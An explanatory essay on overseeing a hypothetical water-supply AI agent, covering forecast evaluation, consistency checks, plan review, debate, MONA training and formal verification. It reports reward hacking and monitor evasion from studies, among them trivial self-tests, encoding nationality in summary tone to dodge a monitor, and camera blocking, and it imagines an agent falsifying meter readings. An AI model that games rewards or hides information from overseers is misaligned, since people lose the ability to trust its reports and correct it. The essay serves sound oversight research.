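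A low score can also just mean that the events were easy to predict. If serious pollution occurs on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who predicts a 1% chance every day scores 0.0099 without knowing anything about any particular day. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model's score with that of a forecaster who always gives the overall rate.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Lower scores are better, and an agent that believes there is a 30% chance of a burst expects to score 0.21 if it says so and 0.25 if it says 10%. But this works only if someone observes the outcome and scores it correctly. If the council scores forecasts of water quality using laboratory tests that cannot detect the solvent,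 the agent gets its best score by predicting the test results rather than the actual water quality.

### How good AI forecasters are

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. In 2024 results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. The general public scored 0.121 and leading language models scored 0.122 to 0.136. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professional forecasters ahead of AI systems but projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

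The change came sooner. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times, which also reported the win. The best systems come from start-ups that add research tools and procedures to general language models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that the general models are about six months behind.

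*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) points out that "parity" here means the institute could not distinguish the two groups statistically. Its author, a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, treats tournament wins as closer to exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. He also reports that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident and sometimes misapply probability. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months of trading, but the most successful of many traders will include some who were lucky.

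### Why the record says less about ten years

If the water agent has predicted one season ahead accurately in the past, that is evidence for its forecasts for next season. The council has at least three reasons to be more cautious about its forecasts for the eighth summer of a ten-year plan.

**Few forecasts have resolved.** In ten years, a weekly forecast of burst mains produces 520 results, but a forecast of the reservoir's lowest level in the decade produces one. If the agent gives a 5% chance each year that the reservoir will fall below 20%, and the true chance is 15%, there is about a one-in-five chance (0.85¹⁰) that it never happens in ten years and the agent's record shows no sign of the error. Research on forecasters has mostly used periods much shorter than ten years. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as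 reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days.

AI systems readily produce long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, the system put the chance at 7%. It gave sensible reasons, but nobody can score the forecast for another 14 years.

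Start-ups partly avoid the wait by giving their systems only the information that was available at some past date, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. The council could give the agent data up to 2016 and ask it to forecast the next ten years. But the agent's language model may have been trained on reports of that decade's droughts, and one decade in one town is a single case. Records from many towns would help more, as long as their droughts did not all come from the same weather.

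**Nobody has tried the plan before.** The council wants to know what will happen if it buys water, drills the borehole or raises bills. These questions call for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts consulted for the *Agenda* said the systems had probably improved since then but were still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters.

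Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what an action causes. Imagine these records from 100 years of water management in similar towns:

| | Bought water | Did not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Dry years | Reservoir fell below 20% in 6 of 15 | Fell in 4 of 5 |
| Other years | None | Fell in 0 of 80 |

The reservoir fell below 20% in 40% of the years when a town bought water, and in about 5% of the years when it did not. A forecaster who reported only these figures would be accurate, but the council might conclude that buying water empties reservoirs. In dry years, buying halved the risk from 80% to 40%. The agent needs a causal model to tell these apart, and records from other towns cannot fully test that model for a borehole that does not exist yet. (The same problem limits how well an observer can predict the agent's own choices in new conditions.)

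**People respond to the plan.** Once the neighbouring utility learns that the town must buy water whenever the reservoir is below 40% at the end of May, it can raise its price every June. Households that pay more may fix dripping taps, or drill private wells that draw on the same groundwater. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised forecasts of the effects of government policy for relying on patterns of behaviour that the policy itself could change. A forecast can also change behaviour. If the agent announces a 60% chance of rationing in August, people may save enough water to prevent it, and the forecast would then score poorly even though the warning was useful.

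The council can still learn from short-range forecasts if it chooses ones that test parts of the long-range plan. The agent can forecast how much water each new main will save, how demand will respond to the first rise in bills, and how the borehole will perform in a pumping test. These forecasts give the council milestones to check while the plan runs.

### Consistency checks

Some forecasts are wrong whatever happens. If the agent gives a 30% chance of a drought next year and a 40% chance of a drought with rationing, at least one of the figures must be wrong, because every drought with rationing is also a drought.

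*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using contradictions like this to test AI systems on questions where people cannot tell which answers are correct. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his record. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve.

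A bookmaker could exploit the agent's two figures. He pays the agent 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if there is a drought, and charges the agent 40p for one that pays £1 if there is a drought with rationing. He therefore starts 10p ahead. If there is no drought, neither ticket pays. If there is a drought with rationing, the payments cancel out, and if there is a drought without rationing, he gains another £1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

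The same contradiction guarantees a worse Brier score than necessary. Changing both figures to 35% improves the average score in every case:

| What happens | 30% and 40% | 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| No drought | 0.125 | 0.1225 |
| Drought without rationing | 0.325 | 0.2725 |
| Drought with rationing | 0.425 | 0.4225 |

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a measure of inconsistency based on this idea. It measures how much someone could be sure of improving the forecasts by correcting them without knowing the outcome. The council's engineer can compute it for many related questions at once. For instance, the chance of both a drought and rationing should equal the chance of a drought multiplied by the chance of rationing if there is a drought. The chance that the reservoir falls below 20% at some point in the decade cannot be lower than the chance that it does so in the eighth year.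 The engineer should ask these questions in separate sessions so that the agent cannot adjust each answer to match the last.

Inconsistency is often a sign of inaccuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), models that did better on some checks, especially those involving conditional probabilities, also tended to have better Brier scores. The link is imperfect, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that models differed more in consistency than in accuracy.

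Researchers disagree about how much current models still have this problem. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models already handled simple cases well, such as events that cannot both happen. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) found that forecasting agents still contradict themselves on related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% or at least 5%. The findings may differ because of the questions used. *Dutch Books for Language Models* found more inconsistency where forecasts had many logical connections, even in models that did well on simpler sets. A ten-year water plan has a great many such connections between its rainfall, prices, pipes and bills.

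When an agent gives conflicting figures, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* compares the reasoning behind them to find where it diverges, which improved both consistency and accuracy. The comparison might show that the agent assumed a wet winter for one question and a dry winter for the other, so the council would know to investigate that assumption. Averaging the figures would also remove the contradiction, but could move a good forecast towards a bad one.

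Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. An agent that gives a 5% chance of drought and a 2% chance of drought with rationing is consistent, but its estimates may be far too low if the climate is getting drier. An evaluation simulator can also pass, because it answers every question according to what the council believes, and those beliefs may be consistent.

To expose a simulator, the council needs a question that the council itself would answer wrongly. It could drill a monitoring well somewhere it has never tested, seal the laboratory's results, and ask the agent to predict them. If the council expects clean water and the agent correctly predicts solvent, the agent has reported something that a simulator would have left out. If the agent also predicts clean water and the laboratory finds solvent, the agent either lacked this information or did not report it, and the council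 should not rely on its assurances about the borehole.

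## Approving a plan before it is carried out

The council now has the agent's ten-year plan and its forecasts, and must accept the plan, reject it or send it back for changes. Approval protects the town only if council members can judge a plan that none of them could have written, and only if the agent then follows the plan it showed them.

### Is checking a plan easier than making one?

Paul Christiano, who helped name the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, argues that checking work is usually easier than doing it. Reviewing a scientific paper takes far less time than writing one. Investigators often uncover a fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit, and a shopkeeper can tell that a program is useful without knowing how to write one. Such cases are common wherever people delegate work, so Christiano expects that people will be able to delegate to AI systems too.

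Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Suppose the water agent has to choose 20 of 100 leaking mains so that the repairs cost less than £4 million and save at least a million litres a day. There are more than 500 billion billion ways to choose the mains, but checking one choice only means adding up the costs and the water saved. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

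The alignment researcher John Wentworth replies that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that checking is easy in general. For example, anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The agent's choice of 20 mains also becomes harder to check if the council asks whether it is the best choice, because someone then has to rule out all the others.

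Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, illustrates the same difficulty with objects in his house. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as his desk or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would find faults that he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers overlook. He expects work delegated to AI systems to go wrong in the same way, because people do not know what to look for. The discussion of his post includes another example, a product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. Even after the product fails, a worker may be unable to tell whether his own part caused the failure.

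Christiano answers that people can choose what to ask for. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high needs a very precise instrument to check one that is barely over six inches, but she can ask for a higher pile instead. Likewise, the council can send back any plan it does not understand and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth thinks this fails if the planner is trying to deceive people, because it will look for plans that seem clear and sound. The planner needs to hide a fault in only one place, so the council has to search the whole plan.

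Other AI systems could help search a plan for faults. A particular security fault in a program is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, even though it is hard to show that a program has none. Christiano looked at entries to a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that lay people could recognize the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth considers this weak evidence, because people would seldom notice the cases that are too hard to recognize. Christiano suggests studying cases where the truth comes out by other means, such as when someone breaks into a system that reviewers had approved.

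Neither of them has measured how often checking is easier, and how much this matters depends on the job. Christiano says that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That may be enough for a company that hands out thousands of small tasks and can drop an agent after its first bad result. But the town is approving a single ten-year plan, and one missed fault could empty the reservoir.

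### What the council can check in the water plan

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei shows how much tasks differ. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The water plan has parts of all these kinds:

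| Claim in the plan | How the council can check it |
|---|---|
| Ten rises of 2.5% add up to 28% | With a calculator |
| The system can deliver 90 litres a day to 40,000 people | Compare 3.6 million litres a day with the capacity of the pumps and mains |
| The first 20 repairs fit the budget | Add up the contractors' prices |
| No other 20 repairs would save more water | Ask other planners to find a better set, which can disprove the claim but rarely prove it |
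| The plan will not change how many people move to the town | Wait several years, and even then the cause may be unclear |

Preparation can make checking easier. In Wei's example, anyone with the answer key to a mathematics competition can mark a final answer. The council's engineer can build a model of the town's pipes before the agent submits its plan, and can use mechanical proof to check some of the plan's exact claims.

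The council cannot know in advance how many people will move into or out of the town. A reliable supply and low bills might attract a housing developer, or the building work might drive people away. If the population grows by 3% a year, the town will have about 50,700 people after eight years. If the system still delivers 3.6 million litres a day, each person will get 71 litres a day instead of 90.

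The council can apply Christiano's advice by asking for a plan that meets every limit with any population up to 60,000, rather than one that depends on a forecast of migration. At that size, 3.6 million litres a day gives each person 60 litres. An engineer can check this today, along with the effect on the reservoir. The plan may cost more because it allows for people who never arrive. This approach also works only for effects that someone has thought of. If nobody on the council thinks of migration, nobody will ask for a plan that allows for it, which is Wentworth's point about his refrigerator.

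### How well people review an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes in the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They mostly reviewed finished work rather than plans, but like the council, they had to judge a long series of steps they had not carried out themselves.

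In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch the agent work and take over the browser. One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list recipes containing tuna. Ten of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes also went wrong. In six of these, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer.

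The second study tested three ways of summarizing the agent's work. A flowchart showed the steps. A written summary linked each statement to evidence. A specification listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and any assumptions it had made.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
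| Written summary | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The tasks differed between the summaries, so easier tasks may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests another cause. A plan is itself a list of steps, so a council that asks only whether the plan looks sensible may make the same mistake.

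For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, half of which were wrong. Each participant used the new interface for four results and the ordinary one for the other four.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
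| Average time when people caught a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster, but accuracy differed by only two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the whole improvement came from two fewer rejections of correct results. The study is too small to rule out a real benefit, but the rise in confidence is worrying. The green ticks beside completed requirements may be part of the cause. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

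The council can use a list of requirements and assumptions, but someone other than the agent should fill it in. The council can also test how well its reviewers find faults. The engineer could plant ten known faults in copies of the plan, such as a pump with an impossible capacity, and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only four, their failure to find any faults in the original is weak evidence that it has none.

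### Critique and debate

A second AI system can look for faults in an agent's plan and leave people to judge the ones it reports. Suppose a 600-page plan has a fault on one page. An engineer who has time to check 60 pages, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of finding it. If the second system identifies the right page, the engineer only has to check that page.

Researchers at OpenAI have tested this with language models. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues had a model review code containing another model's mistakes. People preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model invented more faults than the human reviewers, but people working with it invented fewer than the model alone. False alarms waste the engineer's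 time, but they do less harm than a missed fault unless there are too many to investigate.

A critic may also be wrong in a way that sounds convincing, so Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should debate in front of a human judge. A debate about the water plan might go like this:

1. One system claims that the plan will give all 12,000 hillside residents at least 50 litres a day in the eighth summer.
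2. The other replies that the hillside pump cannot lift the 600,000 litres a day this requires.
3. The first points out that the pump lifts 900,000 litres a day.
4. The other answers that this is true only when the reservoir is full, and that the pump lifts 500,000 litres when the reservoir is at 27%.
5. The judge looks up the pump's performance at that water level.

Each side has a reason to expose the other's weakest claim, so the judge has to check one number instead of the whole plan. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can check only NP problems unaided can decide every problem in a class called PSPACE by listening to two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

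Real debaters are imperfect, but debate helped judges in a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues. Two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and judges who had not read the story chose between the answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, while weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters could. These experiments used models that are now old, and questions with known answers.

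Debate is therefore most promising where the debaters can point to evidence that the council has not seen, such as a pump's data sheet. It offers less on migration, where neither side has a document that would settle the matter. Wentworth also doubts debate because jury trials are notoriously unreliable, which suggests to him that a jury can fail to verify a real flaw in one side's case even when the other side's lawyer points it out. If both debaters come from the same supplier, they may share a mistake that neither will raise.

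### Training an agent on approval

Reviewers see a plan only after the agent has learned to plan, but the agent's supplier can also use approval during training to influence which plans the agent learns to make. Agents commonly learn from measured results, so training can reinforce any plan that improves the measurements, including a plan to tamper with the meters.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Suppose the water agent recalibrates the hillside meters in March so that they read too high, then leaves the hillside short of water in August. Recalibrating the meters brings no reward in March, and the shortage would reduce the agent's reward in August if the meters were accurate. This is multi-step reward hacking because the agent gains reward only if it takes both steps.

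*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes a way to remove the incentive for such tricks. The training is short-sighted because later rewards do not affect how the agent learns to choose the current step. Instead, the overseer looks ahead and judges how useful the step is likely to be.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state *s*₀ learns to choose the action *a*₀ that maximizes:

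*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + E[*γr*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ*²*r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …]

Here *r* is the reward at each step and *γ* is the discount factor. With MONA, the agent learns to maximize:

*rᴵ*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *rᴬ*(*s*₀, *a*₀)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's approval. With no discounting, the water agent's choice in March might look like this:

| Action | Immediate reward | Later measured reward | Approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
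|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the meters | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Repair the hillside pump | 0 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Ordinary training favours adjusting the meters, whereas MONA favours repairing the pump. The overseer only has to see a better reason for repairing the pump than for adjusting meters that already work; she does not have to detect the fraud.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives using causal influence diagrams, which Friedl and colleagues also used for the weather reporter. An agent has an incentive to control something if arrows lead from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that the decision is meant to maximize. In ordinary training, arrows run from the decision in March through the state of the meters in August to August's reward, so the agent has an incentive to control both the meters' state and the reward. With MONA, the March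 decision is not meant to maximize August's reward, so the agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

The agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so it may learn to mislead her about the current step. But it gains nothing in March from preparing to mislead her in August.

An agent trained on approval can also do better than its teacher. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each step equals the reward that the expert would expect to earn from there on. If the approval equals what the best possible policy would earn, the agent's policy is also the best possible.

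### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback in the first two.

**Writing tests.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem well. The program's reward depended mostly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned lower rewards in training but did better on a separate set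 of thorough tests.

This success depended partly on which tests the scoring model rated highly. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) that the scoring model probably gave higher scores to more thorough tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run an experiment that rewarded correctness alone. If a trivial test had scored as well as a thorough one, MONA would not have trained the agent to favor either. MONA can therefore work when the overseer misses the trick, but only if she rates the honest step at least slightly higher.

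In the loan task, the model summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. The researchers had made up the data so that Welsh applicants should always get the loan and English applicants never should. Income and expenses indicated the right decision in only 70% of cases. The model scored 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average it could get without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

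With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the finances of English applicants more negatively, then use that tone to make its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. Models trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality had little effect on their performance.

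In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one, so a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers based their approval of each step on its calculated value for a policy that did the job as intended. Agents that looked only one step ahead did not cheat, but those that looked far enough ahead did. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the job well, but at some distances it still did well without cheating.

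In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined the released data from a version of this experiment that trained neural networks, then replaced the ideal approval with approval from a learned model. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a step belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

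| Training | Cheated | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are the original results, not an independent repetition. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps; the original experiment used about a million. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the zero may reflect incompetence instead of safety. A longer run could produce an agent that does the job, or one that cheats. The town's overseers would also give imperfect approval, so the council would learn more from the long run, which Heath has not yet done, than from the ideal case.

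### When approval depends on results

Showing the overseer where a step leads might improve her judgment, but it can also bring cheating back, as Farquhar and colleagues found with the loans. After each summary, a separate copy of the language model, which did not learn during the experiment, made the decision, and the researchers used the result as the approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the other copy to use nationality without anyone mentioning it.

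Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to decide whether to approve a step, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts whether the step would help if she finished the job herself. This permits only plans that she could carry out.
2. She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues. The main loan and programming experiments used approval of this kind.
3. She asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market. The traders might foresee a high score without telling her that it would come from cheating.
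4. She finishes the job in a simulator and uses the result. The agent could lead her to complete a trick without realizing it, as happened with the copied model.
5. The agent finishes the job in a simulator. This is almost ordinary training, except that the agent cannot learn tricks that depend on things missing from the simulator.
6. The agent finishes the job in the real world, and the approval is the reward it earns. This is ordinary training.

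The council can still run the agent's plan through the engineer's model of the pipes before approving it. But if the supplier then rewards the agent for doing well in that model, the agent could learn to exploit the model's errors. The supplier should therefore train the agent on people's judgement of each step and use the engineer's model only to check the finished plan.

### What approval-based training cannot prevent

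MONA does nothing to stop an agent from cheating within one step. In the programming experiment, a model sometimes wrote good tests and then a program that listed the expected answer to each test without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. They argue that cheating within one step is usually easier to find because the agent has fewer ways to hide it. This is plausible when the step is a single valve setting but not when it is a 600-page document.

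MONA's protection therefore depends on the size of a step. If the agent writes the whole ten-year plan and receives one approval for it, every trick in the plan is a single-step trick, and MONA doesn't protect against those. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that people can evaluate accurately. For the town, that might be one purchase of water or the design of one new main.

Small steps do not help if the overseer misjudges where they lead. Filan asked Lindner about an objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020. Suppose an agent is writing a book, and the overseer approves the first paragraph because she expects the book to sell well, without realizing that it will turn into propaganda for AI. Her approval rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan. Earlier in the interview, Lindner had accepted that a system much more capable than people might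 make a bad strategy look good, but he expected the strategies such a system would find by default to look worse than plans people understand. That expectation is reasonable for a strange action such as recalibrating a working meter, but less so for an agent that has learned what overseers like, because MONA still rewards making the current step look good.

MONA also does not strictly rule out tricks that take many steps. An agent may stumble into one by taking a first step that looks useful in itself and then discovering how to exploit it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training an agent to search for such tricks.

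**Lost performance.** An agent trained this way will miss good strategies if people can't see their value in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would probably not have found it. The water agent might miss an unusual way of running the pumps that would save a tenth of the town's water. The researchers do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think monitoring and correction can usually deal with reward hacking. They make an exception when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody fully trusts the monitor, which could be the case for a water supply.

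An agent may also cheat for reasons unrelated to the rewards in this stage of training. In one version of the loan experiment, for example, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. With ordinary training, the model still left nationality out of the text and hid it in the tone. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had taught it to avoid mentioning nationality openly, and that this habit shaped what it learned next.

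MONA can correct some existing habits. When the researchers started with a camera-blocking agent that always cheated, MONA training taught it to do the job properly. But that agent cheated during training, where low approval for cheating could change its behaviour. An agent that would cut off the hillside only in a real drought could take an approved action at every step of training, and MONA would then have no bad action to correct.

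## Proving that a plan meets its specification

Some statements about the agent's plan are exact enough to prove. An engineer might prove, for instance, that the reservoir stays above 20% in a particular model of the water supply. The council could easily mistake this for a proof that the agent is safe, so it helps to separate three claims:

1. This plan meets this specification in this world model.
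2. The agent will always produce plans that do.
3. The world model is true.

The engineer can often prove the first. Whether anyone can prove the second depends on how the supplier built the agent. The third is about rain, pipes and people, so nobody can prove it without evidence from observation.

### Checking every sequence of years

Suppose the engineer builds a very simple model of the reservoir, with levels as percentages of its capacity:

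- The level is 70% at the end of this summer.
- Winter adds 30 points in a wet year and 5 in a dry one, up to a maximum of 100%.
- Each summer, the town uses 18 points more than flows in.
- If the level is below 40% at the end of May, the agent buys 15 points of water, which arrive steadily over the summer.

The rule to check is that the level never falls below 20%. The model doesn't give the probability of a dry year, so the rule has to hold for every possible sequence. Ten years that can each be wet or dry make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, and a computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. Engineers call this kind of exhaustive search model checking. The lowest level in any sequence is 22%, which occurs when every year is dry:

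| Dry year | End of May | Water bought | End of summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0 | 57% |
| 2 | 62% | 0 | 44% |
| 3 | 49% | 0 | 31% |
| 4 | 36% | 15 | 33% |
| 5 | 38% | 15 | 35% |
| 6 | 40% | 0 | 22% |
| 7 | 27% | 15 | 24% |
| 8 | 29% | 15 | 26% |
| 9 | 31% | 15 | 28% |
| 10 | 33% | 15 | 30% |

The sixth year is the worst because the level in May is exactly 40%, so the agent buys nothing.

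Trying every case soon becomes impossible. If each month could be wet, normal or dry, ten years would have 3¹²⁰ sequences, or about 2 × 10⁵⁷. The engineer can instead look for an invariant, a condition that stays true from one step to the next once it is true. Here the invariant is that the level is at least 22% at the end of summer. Suppose it holds one year. There are two cases for the next:

- If the level in May is 40% or more, the agent buys nothing. Summer removes 18 points and leaves at least 22%.
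- If the level in May is below 40%, the agent buys water. Winter added at least 5 points to at least 22%, so the level in May is at least 27%. At the end of summer it is at least 27 + 15 − 18 = 24%.

The reservoir starts at 70%, so it never falls below 22%, however many years pass. This proof also covers years that the engineer never listed, because it relies only on winter adding at least 5 points and summer removing at most 18.

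Writing the model down also exposes assumptions that the council can check. If the purchased water all arrived in the last week of summer, the level could drop from 27% to 9% before it came, so the contract with the neighbouring utility needs delivery dates. The proof covers only one of the council's three limits. The agent buys water in six of the ten dry years, and the engineer would have to add prices to the model to check the limit on bills.

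### A drought outside the model

Suppose seven dry years leave the reservoir at 24%, and a very dry eighth winter lowers it by 7 points instead of raising it by 5. In May it is at 17%, which already breaks the rule. The agent buys water as planned, and the reservoir ends the summer at 14%. The proof's reasoning is correct, but its assumption about how much the reservoir rises each winter was false.

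If the engineer adds this severe winter to the model, the computer will find the failing sequence and report it as a counterexample. The council can then look for a plan that survives it. One that works is to buy 25 points whenever the level in May is below 45%. The new invariant is 27% at the end of summer:

- From 45% or more in May, summer leaves at least 27%.
- Otherwise, the level in May is at least 27 − 7 = 20%, and summer ends with at least 20 + 25 − 18 = 27%.

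This plan keeps the level at 20% or above even if every winter is severe. But it may break the limit on bills, and a neighbouring utility in the same drought may not have 25 points of water to sell.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this approach for AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than the water agent. Each system would have a mathematical world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier would produce a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

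With a proof, people can check a plan without understanding the AI system that made it. The system can even supply the proof itself, since a proof is much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. They also expect that in some fields a world model will be simpler than the AI system acting there, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strong player's strategy.

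They rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. The proof about the reservoir reaches the top level for verifiers because it is short enough for people to read and check. The council's limits are only at level 3 out of 7 for specifications, the level for hand-written rules about a few properties. If a neural network trained on weather records supplied the rainfall figures, the world model would be at level 1 out of 5, and the conclusion would be doubtful despite the excellent proof.

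Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much doubt remains after a proof. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. Suppose none of the sixty years in the rainfall record was worse than the model allows. By the calculation for a clean record, the council can be 95% confident that the chance of a worse year is below 4.9%, if the climate stays the same. Over ten years, the guarantee is then 0.951¹⁰, or about 61%. The real figure could be higher, because the plan might survive some years outside the model. Raising the guarantee to 99% would take about 3,000 years of records without an exception, as many as testing the agent directly would take. Climate science, unlike the proof, can provide better evidence than counting years.

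Critics can object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but honest.
- An AI system that is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

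The third reply is the strongest. The second shows at most that a capable AI system could contain an accurate model, not that people could read it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing everything people might do without predicting which they will do. The reservoir model treats households this way, since the proof holds for any use of water up to 18 points. But fewer plans will pass as the list grows.

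Writing the specification is also difficult. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, translating a program from one language to another, has a fairly clear requirement that the new program do the same as the old one and have no security holes. Another, stabilizing the climate without harming ecosystems, requires a definition of a healthy ecosystem and a model of how the climate responds. They warn that a substitute for "harm" that works in normal situations can fail once a capable system starts optimizing for it. They reply, fairly, that most other approaches to safety also need a specification, though this doesn't make it any easier to write.

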